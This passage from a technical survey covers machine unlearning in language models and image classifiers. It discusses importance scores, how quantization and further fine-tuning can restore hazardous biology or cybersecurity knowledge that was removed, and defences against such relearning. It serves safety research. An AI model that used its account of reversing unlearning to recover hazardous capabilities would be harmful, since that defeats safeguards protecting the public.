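Influence unlearning lost a quarter of the retained couches, despite its nearly perfect result in the first column. Both it and gradient ascent barely distinguished the couches to be removed from those to be kept. SalUn's mask did not protect the retained couches either. Accuracy on them was lower than with random labels alone, although SalUn also forgot slightly more.

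The loss barely changes the overall average because so few of the retained images are couches. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and removing 250 couches leaves 250 among the 49,750 retained images. A drop of 25 percentage points in accuracy on those couches lowers overall retained accuracy by 0.13 points.

Couches have just as little influence on an importance score computed on the same retain set. Suppose one weight has an importance of 10 for every couch and zero for every other image, which averages to 0.05. A second weight has an importance of 0.1 for every image, so it also averages 0.1. The couch weight scores half as high, although the same small change to it does 100 times as much damage to a couch. For a language model that has to forget facts about a virus, a few passages on vaccines in a large sample of web text might play the role of the couches.

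Further training on the retain set repairs only part of the damage. Dolgova and Stich prove, in a simplified model with random labels, that training on all the retained examples can make the unlearned model match one retrained without the forget set on those examples, but not on unseen examples near the forget set. The remaining error on an unseen example depends on how much of it lies in the span of the forgotten examples.

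They propose training a small network only on the retained images most similar to the forget set, then replacing the random labels with its predictions. The main model then recognised 97.4% of retained couches and 53.4% of removed ones. These results were much closer to those of retraining, though accuracy on test couches was still 6.6 points too low. When they chose the small network's training images at random, the main model recognised only 20.0% of removed couches, far fewer than a retrained model.

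This suggests that developers should oversample the forget set's neighbours when they compute importance scores, although the study did not test that. To find which retained examples are at risk, Dolgova and Stich take one gradient ascent step on a copy of the model and measure how much accuracy falls at different levels of similarity to the forget set. This test requires no retrained model, so developers could also use it to choose a retain set. The experiments cover only image classifiers, and neighbours may be harder to recognise in language models, where facts may share a method but not a topic.

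### When the neighbours are dual-use knowledge

A retrained classifier shows how well the model should recognise each couch. Hazardous knowledge often has no such reference, because people disagree about what the model should keep. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example of high-school chemistry. Removing all of it might make a model less useful for building a weapon, but would also remove a lot of harmless and useful knowledge.

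*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes two further difficulties. A model can combine individually harmless pieces of knowledge into a harmful ability, so there may be no separate body of text to forget. Removing knowledge can also make the model itself less safe. For example, a model that no longer understands a type of software vulnerability may miss it in code it reviews or introduce it into code it writes.

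Importance scores cannot determine which uses deserve protection. If a developer includes texts on secure programming in the retain set, the scores rise for weights that both secure programming and hacking depend on, and the model keeps more of its ability to hack. If the developer leaves those texts out, the scores give secure programming little protection. When both uses depend on the same direction, a projection must either block the update or let it damage secure programming, however accurate the scores are. Barez and colleagues argue mainly from examples and do not measure how often this happens. Their argument applies less to personal data, where a developer can usually identify the records to remove.

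### Scores that go out of date

Importance scores describe the original weights, but unlearning changes those weights. An ability can therefore lose protection during training if it comes to depend on weights that had low scores at the start.

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, measured this change in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. AIM removes what the model knows about particular people when the developer no longer has the images of everyone else. It stores the diagonal Fisher for all the images, F_full, before any deletion request arrives. When a request comes, it computes the Fisher for the forget images, F_forget, and updates the part of the model that processes images by

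d = −η(F_full − F_forget)⁻¹g,

where g is the forget gradient and η the learning rate. The difference between the two matrices stands in for the retain-set Fisher, so AIM divides each step by its importance to the retained people without needing their images. It uses the same scores throughout training.

After unlearning, Lee and colleagues recomputed the diagonal Fisher on the retained data and compared it with the original scores. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional, was 0.78 after removing 5% of the people, 0.67 after 10% and 0.79 after 15%. For the forgotten people, it was between 0.61 and 0.66. They consider the retained scores stable enough that the stored values remain valid.

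That judgement is hard to confirm from the similarities alone. Fisher scores are never negative, so even unrelated sets of scores have a positive cosine similarity. For two independent sets drawn from an exponential distribution, it would be about 0.5. Real scores are usually more uneven, which would lower that figure, so 0.67 probably reflects real agreement. But the scores may still have changed a lot, because a similarity of 0.67 means that 55% of the new set's squared length is perpendicular to the old set. Noise in the estimates is unlikely to explain much of this, because two ways of calculating the retained scores at the original weights had a similarity of almost 0.99, even though they used different images.

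Cosine similarity also depends mostly on the largest scores, while dividing by importance allows the largest steps where scores are small. If two weights have scores of 100 and 0.01 and the second rises to 1, the cosine similarity stays above 0.999, although the second weight has become 100 times as important. AIM limits this problem by adding the average score to every entry before dividing, so the second weight's divisor changes only from about 50 to 51.5. But AIM then treats all weights with scores far below the average almost alike.

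How well AIM preserved knowledge of retained people varied by benchmark. On ReMem, the benchmark behind the similarity figures, exact answers about them fell from 100% to 76.7% when AIM removed 5% of the people, to 78.8% when it removed 10%, and to 69.3% when it removed the 10% in two successive requests. On MLLMU-Bench, accuracy on retained people barely changed, from 39.0% to 38.1% with 5% removed.

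Outdated scores could have contributed to the losses on ReMem, but so could the diagonal approximation or the extra training in the second request. Recomputing the scores partway through and checking whether retention improves would help separate these causes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that fixed scores may fail with longer training or larger steps. Reusing scores is therefore reasonable for short runs with small steps, but the evidence does not support reusing them indefinitely.

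### Do high scores predict lost abilities?

Despite these gaps, there is evidence that Fisher scores carry useful information about forgetting. *MIXSD* (2026) reports experiments in which Qwen3 models learned invented facts, new arithmetic operations or answers to factual questions. The training methods included ordinary fine-tuning, self-distillation (learning from the predictions of a copy of the model that has seen the answer) and MixSD, which trains on text that the original model generates itself, mixing tokens it produces with the new fact in the prompt and tokens it produces without it. For each resulting update d, the study calculated an alignment ratio:

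R = (Σ Fᵢdᵢ² / Σ dᵢ²) / (average of Fᵢ).

A ratio of 1 means the update is as concentrated on important weights as a random one would be on average. In the earlier example with importances of 100 and 1, equal steps on both weights give R = 1, and dividing each step by its weight's importance gives R = 0.02.

The table shows how strongly the average loss on five general tests correlated with this ratio and with the squared length of the update.

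| Model | Checkpoints | Correlation with squared length | Correlation with R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 45 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

The direction of an update therefore predicted lost abilities better than its size did in all three models. A correlation of 0.56 leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained, however, and there are clear exceptions. When the smallest model learned a set of invented facts, it lost 51.5 points with self-distillation, which had a ratio of only 0.49, and 42.3 points with ordinary fine-tuning, which had a ratio of 0.90. Self-distillation probably did more harm because the squared length of its update was about 20 times that of fine-tuning.

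Multiplying R by the squared length gives the quadratic damage estimate, up to a constant. This estimate ranks the two methods correctly for the smallest model but not for the 4-billion-weight model trained on the same facts. In the larger model, the estimate was ten times as high for self-distillation as for ordinary fine-tuning, but self-distillation lost 22.0 points and ordinary fine-tuning lost 39.4. The ratio may therefore predict forgetting partly because it distinguishes between training methods, some of which do more harm for other reasons.

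The Fisher scores came from 979 examples drawn from the same five tests used to measure the losses. The correlations support using importance scores for abilities the sample includes, but do not show that scores from ordinary web text would predict the loss of a rare fact or of harmless knowledge close to the forget set.

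## Whether the knowledge stays removed after quantization and further training

Limiting changes to important weights protects other abilities, but it can also leave the target knowledge in place. A model passes the usual unlearning tests if it stops giving the answers it was meant to forget, and a small change to the weights may be enough for that. If most of the computation behind an answer is intact, a later change to the weights can bring the answer back. Users of open models routinely make such changes when they quantize the weights to save memory or train the model further.

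### How rounding can undo an update

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few levels, usually 16 with 4 bits per weight. Suppose the levels are 0.05 apart and unlearning lowers a weight from 0.1234 to 0.1214. Both values round to 0.10, so the quantized weight is the same with or without unlearning.

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed that quantizing a whole model can restore knowledge it had unlearned. According to *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), they found recovery of up to 83% after 4-bit quantization and attributed it to the small size of the changes to individual weights. To address this, they proposed unlearning with a large learning rate and using a gradient-based saliency score to choose what to update.

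However, rounding doesn't always erase small updates. If unlearning lowers another weight from 0.1264 to 0.1244, the rounded value falls from 0.15 to 0.10, which is 25 times the intended change. When weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, an update of 0.002 moves 1 in 25 of them across a boundary. The average change over many weights is then about the same as before rounding, but it comes from large changes to a few weights. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much of the forgotten knowledge returns.

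### Update sizes and the limit on damage

Sadhu and colleagues measured the updates from gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training all the weights changed them by a root mean square of about 0.0000012, and training only three feed-forward layers raised this to 0.000021. They put the narrowest gap between 4-bit levels at 0.00084, about 690 times the first figure and 40 times the second.

They argue that protecting other abilities makes such small updates unavoidable. If N weights with an average Fisher score of F each move by d, the quadratic damage is ½NFd². Keeping the damage below a tolerance ε then requires

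d ≤ √(2ε/(NF)).

With 8 billion weights, ε = 0.02 and F = 1, each weight can move by at most 0.0000022. Training fewer weights allows larger changes to each.

This limit depends heavily on the assumption that F = 1. NF is the average squared length of the gradient, so F = 1 implies a gradient length of about 90,000. If the gradient length were 100 instead, each weight could move by 0.002, which is more than the rounding gap. Under this formula, protection could prevent durable unlearning, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

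Quantization also restored much less accuracy than it would have if every update had rounded to zero. Gradient ascent on all the weights lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 76.3% to 26.0%, and quantization raised it to 31.0% rather than back to 76.3%.

### MANSU's minimum update size

Sadhu and colleagues propose MANSU, which combines localization, importance scores and a minimum update size:

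1. Estimate how much each feed-forward layer contributes to the forgotten answers, keep the five highest-scoring layers (the "circuit") and freeze everything else.
2. Run gradient ascent on the forget set with a KL penalty on the retain set, skipping weights with high diagonal Fisher scores on the retain set.
3. After training, enlarge every non-zero change smaller than 0.00084 to that size, keeping its sign.

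Step 3 probably affects nearly every changed weight. Training ran for at most 30 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, and the optimizer moves a weight by roughly the learning rate or less at each step. The changes would therefore be at most about 0.00003, and step 3 would enlarge them at least 28-fold. Weights that the Fisher mask froze don't change, but all the others move by the same amount, however important they are.

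These updates are likely to survive quantization, but this is not guaranteed because they can be smaller than the gap between quantization levels. The narrowest gap is about 0.0012 for a typical weight scale in these layers, and Sadhu and colleagues set the minimum update size at 70% of that to allow gentler updates. Many weights also lie where the gaps are wider.

The table shows results for removing biology knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Guessing would give 25% on both tests. GU projects updates away from directions with high curvature on the retain set.

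| Method | WMDP biology (%) | After 4-bit quantization (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3 | – | 60.3 |
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 26.0 | 31.0 | 23.5 |
| Gradient ascent, three layers | 54.7 | 57.3 | 48.3 |
| NPO | 44.3 | 42.3 | 56.3 |
| GU with SimNPO | 23.0 | 23.0 | 20.0 |
| MANSU | 43.0 | 39.0 | 57.3 |

After unlearning with MANSU, quantization lowered accuracy on the forgotten material in all eight combinations of two models and four forget sets. But NPO, which has no minimum update size, did almost as well. Sadhu and colleagues describe the forget test as having 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance. The unchanged score for GU with SimNPO means little because that model was already no better than guessing on the biology questions or MMLU.

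Qwen3-8B provides a fairer test of GU's curvature projection, as it kept an MMLU score of 71.5% after GU with SimNPO removed cybersecurity knowledge. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 53.7% to 33.3%, but quantization raised it by 11 points to 44.3%, restoring more than half of the loss. With SimNPO alone, quantization raised accuracy by 13.3 points. Projection therefore did not prevent or worsen recovery in this test.

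MANSU's MMLU score in the table is uncertain. When Sadhu and colleagues varied the minimum update size, they listed 57.3% next to a loss of 11.5 points, but that loss would leave 48.8%. The lower figure would fit the neighbouring settings, which scored 50.1% with a smaller minimum and 47.9% with a larger one. The score is also weak evidence about abilities outside MMLU, because the retain penalty used MMLU questions, though not those in the test.

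### Does freezing the rest of the model make Fisher scores unnecessary?

In an appendix, Sadhu and colleagues argue that freezing everything outside the circuit is enough to protect other abilities, without a Fisher projection. One provable benefit of freezing is that it never increases the worst-case damage from an update of a given length, because the steepest curvature within a subset of weights can't exceed the steepest curvature in the whole model.

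The damage can still be large if the circuit contains weights that other abilities depend on. In the earlier example with retain importances of 100 and 1, moving only the less important weight produces a forgetting of 2 and damage of 2. Moving only the more important weight causes damage of 200 for the same forgetting, about four times as much as moving both equally. The proof also assumes that the update lies in directions of zero curvature within the circuit, which freezing the other weights does not ensure.

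The experiments support using the Fisher scores. Without the Fisher mask, MMLU accuracy was 44.9% instead of 57.3%, and the model also forgot slightly less. Replacing the circuit with five random layers gave 47.0% on MMLU and 50.0% on the biology questions. This result supports localization more strongly than Lee and colleagues' results do, but it comes from a single random choice of layers.

### Telling reversible from irreversible forgetting

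Sadhu and colleagues did not test whether further training undoes MANSU's unlearning. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested this for other methods in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They call forgetting reversible if brief further training nearly restores the original score on the forget set, and catastrophic if unlearning also ruins performance on the retain set.

One study applied 100 removal requests to Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, using gradient ascent on research abstracts and computer code. At a low learning rate, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 9.1% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 6.2% on the retain set. Training on the forgotten texts then raised these scores to 80.0% and 65.0%, so the model's knowledge was still largely intact. At a learning rate six times as high, both scores fell to zero and stayed below 3% after retraining, so the damage to retained knowledge lasted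 along with the forgetting.

In another run, unlearning reduced forget-set accuracy to zero. Training on a tenth of the forgotten texts raised it to 67.3%, and training on a larger amount of unrelated text raised it to 65.7%, so recovery did not require the forgotten texts. Quantizing the same unlearned model restored nothing. Passing a quantization test therefore does not show that the knowledge would stay removed after further training.

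Xu and colleagues also compared the distributions of empirical diagonal Fisher information values in the original, unlearned and relearned models. After reversible forgetting, relearning brought the distribution back towards the original. After irreversible forgetting, the distribution stayed shifted towards smaller values, which means that the outputs had become less sensitive to the weights.

This comparison could miss important changes. If two weights with scores of 100 and 1 swap scores, the distribution stays the same even though the model now depends on different weights. Low scores can also mean that the model has become very confident, as seen in the weaknesses of EWC.

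One proposed way to predict recovery before any relearning is to measure how far the model's average hidden states have moved, using the two main directions of variation in each layer. Across different learning rates on one model, larger distances predicted worse recovery, but no single threshold works for all models. At a distance of 31.7, Yi-6B recovered almost completely, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at 33.9, recovered only 0.2% accuracy.

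### Relearning after importance-weighted unlearning

Xu and colleagues also tested WAGLE, which uses importance scores to choose the weights that unlearning may change. They combined it with gradient difference and then trained the models on either retained or unrelated text.

| Model and relearning data | Forget accuracy: original / unlearned / relearned (%) | Retain accuracy: original / unlearned / relearned (%) |
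|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, retained text | 78.9 / 37.8 / 46.9 | 65.5 / 55.9 / 58.3 |
| Yi-6B, unrelated text | 78.9 / 27.8 / 31.5 | 65.5 / 51.4 / 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, unrelated text | 78.3 / 48.5 / 53.2 | 63.0 / 56.5 / 59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, unrelated text | 76.4 / 42.6 / 49.8 | 63.5 / 53.5 / 56.2 |

Most of the forgetting survived, and Xu and colleagues describe it as seemingly irreversible and non-catastrophic. But the models also lost 6 to 14 points on the retain set. These tests did not use the forgotten texts, although a small fraction of those texts had been enough to reverse the other methods. The tests also did not include a version without the WAGLE mask at the same settings, so the importance scores may not explain the durability.

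Evidence on other importance-weighted methods is mixed. In LACUNA, much of the personal data removed with AlphaEdit and MemFlex resurfaced, while RepSelect kept most of its effect on biology questions after relearning. No published work appears to test whether unlearning with CrispEdit or CurvDelta survives quantization or relearning.

### Changes that relearning reverses slowly

Low-curvature updates might be durable, because relearning may most easily restore the directions that matter most to other abilities. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used principal component analysis to rank directions in the feed-forward activations of Llama-3.1-8B by how much the activations vary along them on forget text. Gradient ascent mainly changed the few dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much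 less of the change in the many minor directions, where activations vary little.

They explain the difference with a linear approximation of training. If the activations have variance σ² along a direction, the share of the change that T steps of relearning reverse is about

1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where c is a constant. Suppose relearning reverses 90% of the change along one direction. Along another with a hundredth of the variance, the same training reverses only 2.3%, and reaching 90% would take 100 times as many steps. The approximation assumes that the relearning data has the same dominant directions as the forget set.

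Their method, MCU, removes the mean and the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. To distinguish restored knowledge from newly taught facts, they retrained the model on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the other 20%. For cybersecurity, accuracy after retraining was 55.8% with a loss that disrupts feed-forward outputs and 52.0% when they added MCU. CIR's filter was much more robust than MCU alone, with an accuracy of 37.2%, and using both lowered accuracy to 31.6%.

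The choice of directions mattered. Removing 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones, with CIR still in place, resulted in 37.6% accuracy after relearning. However, MCU also weakened the initial forgetting. Accuracy before relearning was 25.9%, compared with 20.2% for CIR alone. This difference accounted for about half of the reduction in how much accuracy relearning recovered.

MEMIT and AlphaEdit already avoid the input directions that ordinary text uses most. If the forget set has the same dominant directions, avoiding them could both protect other abilities and slow relearning. This is still a conjecture for these editors because MCU uses different activations and a different loss. Xiao, Xu and colleagues did not test whether changes in minor components survive quantization.

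### Varying the learning rate

A relearning test at a single learning rate can make a method look durable when it isn't. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested nine methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including RMU, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, which was designed to resist further training. They counted the training steps each model needed to exceed 60% on WMDP's biology questions.

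At the lowest learning rate, TAR's accuracy was only 30.7% after 510 steps. At the highest, it passed 60% after about 66 steps, while the other eight methods took between 20 and 63 steps. A model whose developers had filtered hazardous text from its training data took about 126 steps. No earlier method prevented relearning at every learning rate.

None of the nine methods uses importance weighting, so the result does not apply directly to EWC, CurvDelta or WAGLE. It does mean that claims of durability for these three need tests at several learning rates. The original model scored only 48.2% in this test, so some of the gain needed to reach the 60% target must have come from learning the task or new facts rather than recovering removed knowledge. The original model reached the target in as few as 10 steps, so unlearning still caused some delay.

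Rosati and colleagues built a defence, SpecDef, which makes the curvature of the loss extremely high while leaving the model's answers almost unchanged. Stable training needs smaller steps where curvature is higher, so ordinary fine-tuning either diverges or makes no useful progress. When the defence was set strong enough, training diverged at every learning rate they tried.

SpecDef slows further training rather than removing knowledge, and Rosati and colleagues prove that it can't provide lasting security. An attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore fast training, and the work this takes grows linearly with the size of the model. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, but it doesn't rule out a method that removes the information itself.

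### Choosing the weights before training

Importance scores have to find knowledge after training has spread it through the model. Selective gradient masking avoids this problem by reserving weights for unwanted knowledge before pretraining starts. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve some attention heads and feed-forward units in every block and treat three kinds of text differently:

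- Text labelled as unwanted can change only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as acceptable passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learns to work without them.
- Text without a confident label can change all the weights.

After pretraining, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. LACUNA also confined facts to chosen weights during training, but did so to test methods that had to find those weights.

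Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, then removed its knowledge of biology by deleting the weights reserved for it. The model needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology to match the loss of an ordinary model, compared with 13 million after unlearning with RMU. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without the medicine, chemistry and environment articles as well needed 92 million. These filtered models are the more informative comparison, because even a model that has never seen a text can learn it later. Deleting the reserved weights was about as durable as leaving the articles out of training.

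The method also tolerates labelling errors better than filtering. Once the reserved weights specialise in a topic, unlabelled text on that topic also mostly changes those weights. In a separate experiment on children's stories in English and Spanish, less of the unwanted language leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. These models are tiny compared with current ones, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues at larger sizes.

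Masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6% in terms of compute. A larger limitation is that the developer must choose the topics before pretraining. The method can't help with a later request to delete a particular person's records unless the developer anticipated it.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to models that have already been trained. Its method, REX, applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward modules called experts. REX copies the experts that the router uses more often for hazardous text than for general text. Further training on hazardous text updates only the copies, while training on general text updates the original experts with the copies left out. The developer then deletes the copies and uses a light round of RMU to suppress hazardous knowledge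 that remains elsewhere in the model.

Deleting the copied hazardous experts from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 48.4 points and changed MMLU accuracy by less than 3 points. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, biology accuracy rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX, and from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU, the strongest competing method. But Jin and colleagues reattached the hazardous experts for this fine-tuning and deleted them afterwards, so those experts could absorb some of the returning knowledge. Someone who fine-tunes the public model would not have them, so the knowledge could return faster.
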